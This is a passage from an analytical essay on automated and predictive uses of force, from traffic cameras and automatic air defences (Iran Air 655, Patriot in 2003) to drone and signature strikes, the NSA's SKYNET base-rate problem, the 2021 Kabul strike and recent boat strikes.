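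There is evidence against this slippery-slope argument. The legal scholar Orin Kerr holds that courts restore the balance when a new technology gives the police much more power, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court did extend constitutional protection to mobile-phone location records. Voters have also pushed back. Iowa City moved in 2013 to ban red-light cameras, drones and number-plate readers. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on red-light cameras in 2015, and 59 per cent of voters supported a ban.

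These revolts show that familiarity doesn't always produce acceptance. But red-light cameras provoke unusually strong opposition because they lead to fines. Drivers have no reason to think about a plate reader that stores the time and place of every passing car but isn't used to issue fines. The theory in *Privacy Nicks* fits such plate readers better than it fits red-light cameras. The paper accordingly gives little weight to tests based on people's expectations, and favors rules on how companies design devices and bans on some devices.

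Records collected for one purpose can be used for another. The Lab @ DC's *Messaging high-risk drivers* (2025) describes how a research team working with Washington's transport department used traffic camera tickets to build a model that predicts which vehicles are most likely to crash. The team then ran a randomised trial in which owners of the highest-risk vehicles received a text message, a letter or both, to test whether a personal warning would change how they drove. A warning is a mild use of such a prediction and may save lives, but the model uses records of past offences to single people out for crashes that have not happened.

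## Defensive weapons that fire by themselves

### A trigger and a charge

A land mine is an explosive charge with a trigger. Soldiers bury a simple pressure mine, arm it and leave, and anything heavy enough to push down the plate sets it off. The trigger handles both surveillance and analysis, because it only registers whether a weight exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the mine's entire target profile, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can. Mines like this took people out of the loop long before computers existed.

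A mine stays armed after the war ends and the soldiers who knew where they buried it have gone home. In 1997, governments agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and most states have joined it. Automatic guns and missile batteries can also fire without an order, but they have met much less opposition. Their sensors measure more than weight, and their crews can switch them off.

### From a radar echo to a burst of fire

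Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that at least 89 countries had such systems. Radars and computers have since improved, but the operating principle is the same.

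Phalanx, an American gun that protects a ship at close range, is a good example because its rules are so short:

1. *Detection.* The radar sends out radio signals and picks up their reflections.
2. *Tracking.* Successive reflections show where an object is, how fast it is moving and where it is heading.
3. *Classification.* The computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits. The gun ignores anything slower or faster, though the crew can adjust the limits.
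4. *Priority.* If several objects pass these checks, a close-in gun generally takes the most imminent threat first.
5. *Firing.* The gun fires at the object, either on an operator's approval or by itself.

None of these steps identifies what the object is. Phalanx treats any object that moves like a missile as a missile, even if it is an aircraft.

Patriot, an American missile battery that entered service in the mid-1980s, protects a much larger area, so it needs more information. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and software in a command vehicle classifies each one and shows it to two operators as a symbol. Crews of such systems generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so the computer can work out where it is safe to shoot. Many missile batteries can also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should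 answer automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that in practice the query can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or an ally with a broken transponder.

Missile batteries also prioritize targets differently from ships' guns. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and assesses whether the rocket is worth intercepting.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's operators are in the loop and make the critical decisions with the computer's help. In automatic mode, they are on the loop. Once an operator has set the battery to "ready", it can fire without further human action, and the operators have a few seconds to stop it. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that the difference between the modes can disappear in practice, because an operator who must approve a shot at machine speed has no more time to think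 than one who can only veto it.

### Speed, and why few people objected

Traffic agencies automated because they had too many cases, while navies and air-defence forces did so mainly because they had too little time to react. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, naval planners worried that their defences could not react quickly enough, and the US Navy brought Phalanx into service at the end of the 1970s. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. If an officer needs fifteen seconds to read the screen, ask a question and give an order, a missile detected at that distance will hit the ship before the gun fires.

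Active protection systems, which defend tanks by intercepting rockets and missiles at close range, can have much less time to react. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the system could stop one launched from ten metres. The crew can switch the system off but cannot judge any particular shot, and all 17 models in the survey were designed to work without approval. The United States pioneered this technology but had not fielded it by 2017, partly because the explosive rounds that many models fire could hurt civilians or friendly troops near the tank.

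Whether an automatic weapon is acceptable therefore depends on more than speed. Phalanx and Patriot mostly targeted missiles and rockets, which have nobody on board. They protected a known place, such as a ship or a base, and their commanders could turn them on when they expected an attack and off afterwards. Designers also adjusted what a weapon could fire at to suit its surroundings. Phalanx can fire at small boats as well as missiles, but Centurion, a close-in gun for use on land, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

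These conditions can fail even when the weapon works normally. An airliner may fly near a warship, or allied jets may fly over a battery set up to stop missiles.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes after the ship's radar picked up the airliner, the *Vincennes* destroyed it with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

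The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers, displays and missile controls. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, navy leaders feared for weeks that Aegis had mistaken an airliner for a fighter. But navies reserve Aegis's fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship missiles, and in this case the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found discrepancies on almost every important point.

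| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when the first missile left | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Only Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, with a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | None: Aegis could not determine it | F-14 |

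The investigators had a plausible explanation for the transponder error. The sailor identifying aircraft had set his equipment to query them at the distance of Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the military code he read may have come from another aircraft on the ground there. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen, where the crew's own mistake then appeared alongside accurate radar data.

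The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to read it as a number on their consoles. The petty officer who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending had a console that showed it climbing. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure what is happening misperceives data that doesn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking the console in front of him.

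Bode and Watts put more weight on how Aegis numbered its tracks. The airliner was first track 4474, but the system automatically renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to an American naval aircraft far away. Fogarty's timeline shows that one operator briefly called up 4474 and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. The mix-up may explain the wrong speed, but it does not obviously explain the wrong altitude, because that aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

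Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it on the gunboats and a jammed gun. When one officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner was inside a civilian corridor 20 miles wide, but the screen showed the corridor as a single line, and Rogers thought flying three or four miles off the centre was suspicious. The airliner also did not answer repeated radio warnings. The previous year, the captain of another American ship, the USS *Stark*, had held his fire, and an Iraqi jet had hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot first.

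The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. The report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching as hostile even if nobody had called it an F-14. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew of culpable conduct, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew Crist's letter of censure to the air-threat adviser.

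Fogarty said only that Aegis had measured the aircraft's flight correctly, which does not mean that the machine should have made the decision. Aegis could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, and its operators had entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14. An automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would have killed the same passengers. The navy needed displays that made a climb obvious and procedures that required someone to check a frightening report before repeating it. Crowe recommended work on the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to Bode and Watts, the navy then spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis interface.

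### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq began with a software error. The US Army ran its batteries in automatic mode to defend against ballistic missiles, as it had in the 1991 Gulf War. In March, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's. According to the British defence ministry, as quoted by Bode and Watts, the crew launched because the Tornado did not respond to the friend-or-foe query and its track met all the classification criteria.

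On 25 March another battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot's instruments warned him that a radar was targeting him, and he destroyed the battery. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. They made up 2 of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18 per cent, a rate the army called unacceptable.

Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they illustrate a general problem with looking for something rare. If a battery tracked 2,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles, and correctly classified every missile and 99.9 per cent of the aircraft, it would still flag two friendly aircraft. Two of the crew's twelve alarms, or one in six, would be false, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the software as 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft.

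Patriot's operators could not easily catch such errors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for many years, found that operators had few chances to influence the system's decisions in automatic mode. They saw each target as a symbol, which the software had already classified. To reject that classification, they had to understand how the software could go wrong, and they had only seconds to decide.

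After the war, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing. Hawley judged that this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too soon for the crew to ask. Crews also got slightly longer training, though Bode and Watts report that its form did not change much.

The value of automatic fire also depends on how many missiles it stops, and Patriot's early record is in dispute. According to official figures for the 1991 war, it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A report commissioned by a congressional committee put the figure below 9 per cent. If the lower figure is right, accepting some risk to friendly aircraft is much harder to justify.

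The *Vincennes* crew overrode accurate data, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. Telling operators to trust the machine more would have made the Patriot problem worse, and telling them to trust it less would not have helped aboard the *Vincennes*. Both crews also treated an aircraft's failure to answer as evidence of hostility, although it can have innocent causes.

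### A sentry gun that looks for people

In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin and its partners completed the SGR-A1, a gun turret designed to guard the border with North Korea. It uses ordinary and infrared cameras to detect people by their heat and movement. It can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, but it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. A person walking towards a border may be a soldier, a defector or someone who is lost, whereas a missile flying towards a ship is almost certainly an attack.

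Sources disagreed about whether the SGR-A1 could fire without a human operator. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described both a fully automatic mode and a manual one, and several news outlets repeated this. A Samsung spokesman denied it in 2010, saying the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen agree with the company. They write that the gun alerts an operator, who takes control, warns the person through a loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. They also contradict press reports that South Korea installed the guns in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. They note that the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there and that the army tested the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq before retiring it. No public test seems to have settled what the software could do, but the reports of human control are more consistent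 with how armies used such guns.

It is clearer that another South Korean sentry gun, DODAAM's Super aEgis II, can fire by itself. DODAAM originally designed it to detect, warn and shoot without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. It kept a mode in which the operator only supervises and one with no supervision. According to DODAAM, every customer has chosen the password mode.

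These buyers could be cautious because there is much more time to decide whether to fire a sentry gun than a ship's gun. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, and that person would take more than half an hour to walk to it. Armies wanted sentry guns because cameras don't get tired or bored, which is a reason to automate watching but not shooting.

### Did practice lower the standard?

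Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many want a rule requiring meaningful human control over each use of force. Bode and Watts argue that air defence had weakened this standard before the talks began. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied several shootdowns in detail. As machines took over tasks, they say, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, with little left to do except catch its rare errors very quickly. Armed forces came to regard this as normal without any public debate, and a treaty that accepts current practice would make it the legal standard. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, later urged the British government to acknowledge that weapons with such features were already in wide use.

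Bode and Watts also cite a case from January 2020, when an Iranian crew with a Tor missile launcher shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. By the Iranian commander's account, the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran blamed human error. Bode and Watts object that this puts the responsibility on a junior operator, when others had chosen a short-range radar, a stand-alone launcher and a state of high alert that left him little chance of making the right decision.

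The opposing view is that air defence shows how to keep autonomy within limits. People choose the place, the period and the kind of target in advance, and a commander can stop the weapon at any time. Some lawyers extend this reasoning to sentry guns. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, these lawyers argue that a gun could lawfully fire unsupervised in an area where nobody would reasonably expect civilians and where the circumstances make force proportionate, such as the Korean demilitarised zone. Others reply that a gun that can't recognise a civilian or weigh proportionality can never lawfully fire by itself.

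Bode and Watts make a strong case that operators often have little control. Their evidence that practice lowered the standard of control is weaker, partly because an unspoken norm is hard to observe. A person decided to fire on Iran Air 655, and a person probably made the decision in 2020 too, so these disasters are better evidence of the dangers of haste and poor information than of automatic fire. Armed forces have also sometimes increased human control, as they did with the Patriot rules and the sentry-gun passwords. Bode and Watts regard changes like those to Patriot as tactical adjustments, and they are right that these did not lead governments to reconsider automatic air defence as a whole.

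The claim that these weapons operate within safe limits also has a weakness, because those limits depend on what is around the weapon. A commander who relies on civilians being absent has to know when they arrive, and the weapon's own sensors may not detect them.

Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the weapon selects targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the target it selects. Training can help operators understand the weapon, and better displays can help them follow the situation. Questioning a target takes time, which a crew facing a ballistic missile may not have. A strict rule would therefore force some armies to choose between leaving a city undefended and firing on a classification that nobody has checked.

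## Remotely flown drones and strikes on predicted threats

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began to use force against people it expected to carry out attacks in the future. Speed cameras and Phalanx, by contrast, respond to a driver who has already broken the limit or a missile already in the air. The United States relied heavily on the Predator and then the larger Reaper, which crews flew by remote control. These aircraft had little autonomy, and people approved the strikes, but increasingly on the basis of inferences about who someone was or what he would do.

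### Acting before the attack

Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, for example when an army has massed at the border and received its orders. Preventive force is used against an attack that may come later, which the enemy has not prepared and may not have decided on. The traditional legal test for acting early comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, argued that the need for self-defence had to be so urgent that it left no other means and no time to deliberate. Preventive force fails that test, and most international lawyers reject it because almost any rival might attack one day.

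Pre-emptive and preventive strikes also need different evidence. A pre-emptive strike can be based on something visible, such as massed tanks in a satellite photograph, but a preventive strike depends on a forecast of what people will decide to do. If the strike kills them, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

President George W. Bush argued in 2002 that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long. His administration called acting earlier "pre-emption", but the invasion of Iraq the following year was preventive in the sense used here, because no Iraqi attack was imminent.

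Officials have continued to mix justifications for strikes. On 3 January 2020, a Reaper drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani at Baghdad airport. The Pentagon said he had been developing plans to attack Americans and that the strike was meant to deter future Iranian plans. Two days later, President Donald Trump wrote that Iran had attacked first. To justify retaliation or pre-emption, a government has to show that an attack took place or was coming, whereas deterring unspecified future plans requires hardly any evidence about a particular attack.

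### How a Predator or Reaper strike worked

Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October 2001. A pilot and a sensor operator sat side by side in a control station, often in Nevada, and controlled the aircraft by satellite. The details varied between the military and the CIA, but a typical military strike divided the work roughly like this:

| Task | What people did | What the machines did |
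|---|---|---|
| Choose where to look | Intelligence staff and commanders picked a person, house or road | Collected and stored phone traffic and earlier video |
| Watch | The sensor operator pointed the daylight and infrared cameras | Kept the camera steady and sent the video to several bases at once |
| Interpret | Analysts, often in another state, described what they saw | Very little |
| Decide | A commander gave or refused permission, usually with a legal adviser on hand | Nothing |
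| Strike | The pilot released the missile and the sensor operator held a laser on the target | The missile steered itself towards the laser spot |

The Predator's main contribution was endurance. It could circle a house for most of a day, with fresh crews taking over while it was still in the air, whereas a fighter jet might pass over for a few minutes. Analysts used the video to build up a "pattern of life", a record of where someone went, whom he met and when he slept. As with traffic cameras, easier surveillance produced much more material to analyse, but with drones people still did most of the analysis.

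Drone video from several kilometres up can show that four men put something heavy into a truck, but not what they said to one another, why they met or who was already inside a house they entered. A commander could therefore know precisely where a missile would land and still be badly wrong about the people it would hit.

### A wider meaning of "imminent"

In September 2011, a missile from an American drone in Yemen reportedly killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and reputed al-Qaeda leader. In early February 2013, NBC News obtained an unsigned government paper on the legality of such killings, according to *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis* (Crook, 2013). The Justice Department soon released an apparently identical version, dated 8 November 2011.

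In that paper, the Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), government lawyers considered a strike on a citizen who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an associated force, in a foreign country away from active hostilities. They concluded that the strike would be lawful under three conditions:

1. A well-informed senior official has found that the person threatens the United States with an imminent violent attack.
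2. Capturing the person is not feasible, and the government keeps checking whether that has changed.
3. The operation follows the law of war, which includes accepting a surrender where that is feasible.

The first condition resembles Webster's test, but the lawyers defined "imminent" much more broadly. An official did not need clear evidence that a specific attack would happen in the immediate future. The lawyers cited the hijackings of 2001 to argue that if the government had to wait until preparations were complete, it might have no time left to respond, and the plotters might have disappeared. They said officials should therefore consider how long the chance to strike would last, whether waiting would put more civilians at risk and how likely the strike was to prevent a disaster.

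Under the older test, an official asks how soon the attack will come. The white paper also allows the official to consider how soon the opportunity to kill the suspect will pass, so a suspect who is about to drive into a crowded city can meet its test even if his plot is a year from completion.

The lawyers also treated gaps in the government's knowledge as a reason to act. They told decision-makers to consider that the government might not know of every al-Qaeda plot and so could not be confident that none was about to occur. If a member had recently been involved in activities that posed an imminent threat, and there was no evidence that he had given them up, his role in the group's continuing campaign would support a finding that he was still an imminent threat. A member who had quietly left would have had trouble providing such evidence, especially if he did not know that anyone was looking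 for it.

WCBE's *5 questions about memo on targeted killings* (2013) likewise noted that the government could define both an "imminent" threat and a "feasible" capture very broadly. Under the white paper, capture was infeasible if the host country refused consent or if there was not enough time to carry it out, and undue risk to American personnel could also make it infeasible.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objected that the paper assumed the target's guilt. The lawyers presupposed that he was a senior operational leader and concluded that he needed no judicial process, although a government would normally use that process to establish that he was one. The ACLU also argued that the lawyers relied most on a Supreme Court case about the detention of an American on a battlefield in Afghanistan, which is very different from killing a suspect anywhere in the world.

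The lawyers answered that no court was suited to the question, because a judge would have to supervise "inherently predictive judgments" about when and how to use force. That is a fair description of the problem, and a judge probably couldn't rule in time on a strike against a moving car. But the government often spent months deciding whether to put a name on a list, and a court or an independent panel could have examined the evidence during that time.

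The lawyers had a good argument against waiting for the last moment. A bomb plot gives no visible warning comparable to tanks gathering at a border, so a rule that lets a government act only when the bomber sets out will often be useless. This argument supports acting on evidence of a plot before the plot is ready, but it gives much less support to acting without evidence of any particular plot, which the white paper also allowed.

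According to the Los Angeles Times' *Memo gives U.S. broad powers to kill Al Qaeda targets* (2013), Congress responded mildly because once-controversial practices had become mainstream after a decade of conflict. Later that year, President Barack Obama issued stricter guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and near certainty that the target was present and no non-combatants would be hurt. The word "continuing" kept much of the broad reading of "imminent", since a threat that continues for years is not imminent in the usual sense.

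### Named targets and signature strikes

The people who killed al-Awlaki knew whom they were looking for. Before a strike on a named person, officials can gather evidence about his past, argue over it and put him on a list. The strike can still go wrong if he isn't in the car, if someone else has his phone or if his family is with him.

A signature strike targets people whose names the attackers don't know, based on behaviour such as training with weapons, moving in a convoy towards a border or visiting a compound that militants use. The CIA began using such strikes widely in Pakistan in 2008. Supporters could point out that soldiers in ordinary wars rarely know the names of the people they shoot, and that the law lets them attack members of an enemy force at any time. But soldiers wear uniforms so that others can recognise them, whereas carrying a rifle is weak evidence that someone is a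 militant in a region where many farmers and shopkeepers carry one.

The white paper's reasoning about imminence would not have covered these strikes, because an official who does not know a man's identity cannot conclude that he is personally and continually planning attacks. To justify a signature strike, officials instead have to show from the man's pattern of activity that he belongs to an enemy force, and whether he is about to attack matters less.

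Analysts can correctly identify a target building from patterns of activity and still not know about everyone inside. In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. In April, Obama said the government had relied on hundreds of hours of surveillance and had believed no civilians were present. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda member who officials had not known was there.

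Counts of civilian deaths differ widely. In July 2016, the US government reported that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the strikes, estimated that they had killed between 380 and 801 civilians over the same period.

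One reason is that the government had classified video and intercepts, while the Bureau relied largely on press reports and local sources in places outsiders could rarely visit. Both kinds of evidence can be wrong, and militants and governments have reasons to influence them.

The other reason is how each side decides who was a combatant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. The government denied in 2016 that it did this automatically. Even without such a rule, if officials did not know who a man was before they killed him in a signature strike, the behaviour that led them to strike may be their only evidence of whether he was a combatant.

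The government's figures did not separate signature strikes from strikes on named people, so they cannot show which kind killed more bystanders. The low end of the Bureau's range is more than three times the high end of the government's, which shows how much the estimates depend on definitions.

### SKYNET and the rarity of couriers

Analysts could only watch people they had already found. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, experimented with software that would find suspects by scoring an entire population. The agency's slides, *SKYNET* (2012), describe an attempt to pick out al-Qaeda couriers from about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan. The analysts left out anyone who had travelled outside Afghanistan and Pakistan.

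The software used metadata, the records of when a phone connects, to which mast and with what other number. It turned these records into 80 measurements of how each person travelled and used the phone. It did not listen to calls or trace contacts from known suspects. Another set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET*, lists behaviours that the agency looked for, including taking only incoming calls, swapping SIM cards or handsets excessively, often switching the phone off and repeatedly visiting places of interest. Someone who is short of money and shares a handset might do all of these things, as might someone hiding from the NSA.

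The NSA's analysts had seven known couriers to train the program on. They set one aside, trained the program to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked how it scored the one they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the seven. The best method, a random forest, combines the votes of many simple decision trees. When the analysts set its threshold so that it missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other people. A simpler method, which measured how close each person was to the average courier, wrongly flagged at least 20 per cent.

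An error rate of 0.18 per cent sounds excellent, but almost nobody in Pakistan is a courier. The share of flags that are right depends on this base rate:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{C \times d}{C \times d + (N - C) \times f}$$

Here *N* is the number of people scored, *C* the number of real couriers, *d* the share of couriers that the program detects and *f* the share of other people that it wrongly flags. The slides do not give the number of couriers, so suppose there were 2,000. If the program detected 50 per cent of them, it would correctly flag 1,000. It would also wrongly flag 0.18 per cent of the remaining 54,998,000 people, or about 99,000, so only 1 per cent of its flags would be right.

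Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* arrived at the same figure of 99,000 false positives. It cautioned that the slides were several years old and that the public did not know whether the agency had since refined or dropped the method.

The agency's analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added phone numbers from those reports to the training data, which lowered the measured false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent. The table shows the effect of the lower rate and how much the results still depend on the assumed number of couriers.

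| Real couriers (assumed) | Correct flags | Wrong flags at 0.18% | Share right | Wrong flags at 0.008% | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 99,000 | 0.1% | 4,400 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | 4,400 | 19% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 9% | 4,400 | 69% |

Even the rates are unreliable. With seven test cases, detecting one more or one fewer courier changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points. The seven may also have shared habits that couriers for other groups lacked. When the analysts added phone numbers from the reports, they kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so they chose some of their examples for the behaviour the program was supposed to discover.

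An innocent person can score highly. A reporter who meets militants, for example, has to travel to where they are, much as a courier does. Among people who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to a phone that the NSA thought belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denied belonging to either group.

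The best reply to the base-rate calculation is that analysts didn't have to act on all 100,000 flags, because the program ranked people and they could start with the highest scores. Of the top 500 scores, 21 belonged to phones the agency was already targeting for surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) describes the wider programme as ending in "analytic triage", sorting results for further work. Under the assumptions above, a flag raises the probability that someone is a courier from 1 in 27,500 to 1 in 100, which is a good reason to investigate him but far too weak to justify killing him.

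No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike, and the slides describe the findings as preliminary. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he did not say that this program selected them. An analyst's review of a flagged man may still add little to the score if the analyst uses the same phone records or sees the score first. The same arithmetic applies to civil risk scores and later targeting software.

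### Eight hours over Kabul

People can misread a pattern even when no software is involved. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Commanders expected another attack within days, and intelligence suggested it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

On 29 August, drone crews followed a white Corolla around the city for about eight hours. The car stopped near a building that analysts linked to the local branch of Islamic State. The driver met other men, collected a bag and later helped to load containers that those watching took for explosives. When he pulled into a courtyard near the airport, a crew fired a missile from a Reaper drone.

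The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Journalists who retraced his day found that he had been giving colleagues lifts and filling containers with water to take home. The military at first said a second explosion had confirmed that there was a bomb, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". On 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that it had been a mistake. By then the military thought a gas tank had probably caused any second blast.

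Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Said blamed execution errors, along with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child near the target two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that someone in the strike cell be assigned to challenge the prevailing view, and that units share information better and check again for civilians before firing.

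The crew of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes to decide, which is an obvious explanation for their mistake. The Kabul watchers had most of a working day, but the extra time may have made them more confident without making them better informed. Each stop the car made fitted their theory but would also have fitted an ordinary day's errands, so eight hours of such observations were much weaker evidence than they seemed. A single fact that was hard to explain if Ahmadi was a bomber, such as his employer's name, would have been more useful.

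McKenzie defended the decision as a response to an imminent threat. He was using "imminent" in nearly its traditional sense, because people had just died at the airport and the watchers thought a second bomb was on its way. The narrow reading of the word therefore doesn't prevent this kind of error. It limits how often a government may strike early, but an official who sincerely believes an attack is minutes away will also feel the most pressure to stop checking.

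### Boats accused of carrying drugs

In September 2025, the United States began attacking boats that it accused of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The strikes had killed at least 246 people by 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) reported more than 70 disclosed strikes and noted that no official tally exists.

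Before this campaign, the Coast Guard and police treated smugglers as criminal suspects. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the administration produced a classified legal opinion to justify killing them instead. The opinion covers a secret list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers, whom the government classifies as enemy combatants. Trump says the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Critics reply that Congress has not authorised such a war and that the dead were civilians.

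The government has given different accounts of how it establishes identity. After a briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials did not know the names of everyone they had killed and had said they did not need to positively identify people before a strike. She said officials only had to "prove a connection" to one of the listed groups, as quoted in The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. If her account is accurate, at least some of the attacks closely resemble signature strikes.

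Officials claimed much more about the first boat, which the military attacked on 2 September 2025. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that intelligence officials had confirmed the identities of all 11 people aboard and that all were on a list of approved targets, according to The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat*. A Pentagon spokesman told CNN that the government knew exactly who they were. But *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer told a closed briefing that some of the 11 may have been victims of human trafficking. Almost all the later strikes killed between one and four people, and a smuggler has little reason to carry ten passengers. Bradley's and the senior officer's statements could both be true only if officials had put trafficking victims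 on the target list, so at least one of the statements probably overstates or misdescribes what the military knew.

The threat also had to be inferred through several steps. According to Bertrand, Bradley told lawmakers that the boat was going to transfer its drugs to a larger vessel bound for Suriname, and that the military could not find that vessel. He argued that the shipment might still have reached the United States. For the strike to save an American life, the boat had to be carrying drugs, the transfer had to take place, and the drugs had to reach the United States and kill someone there. Critics add that the fentanyl behind many overdoses usually arrives overland from Mexico. Even the white paper's broad test required a threat of violent attack.

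Many people were involved in the process. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the order authorising attacks on suspected smugglers a month before the first strike, and that he and numerous officers watched the boat on live video. Bradley had a senior military lawyer to consult. The first missile killed nine people and left two clinging to the wreckage. According to Turse, Bradley sought legal advice again and then ordered a second strike, which killed them. U.S. Southern Command published the Pentagon's defence of his decision, that he had acted within his authority to destroy the boat and eliminate the threat. Some legal scholars said that killing survivors would be illegal under any circumstances.

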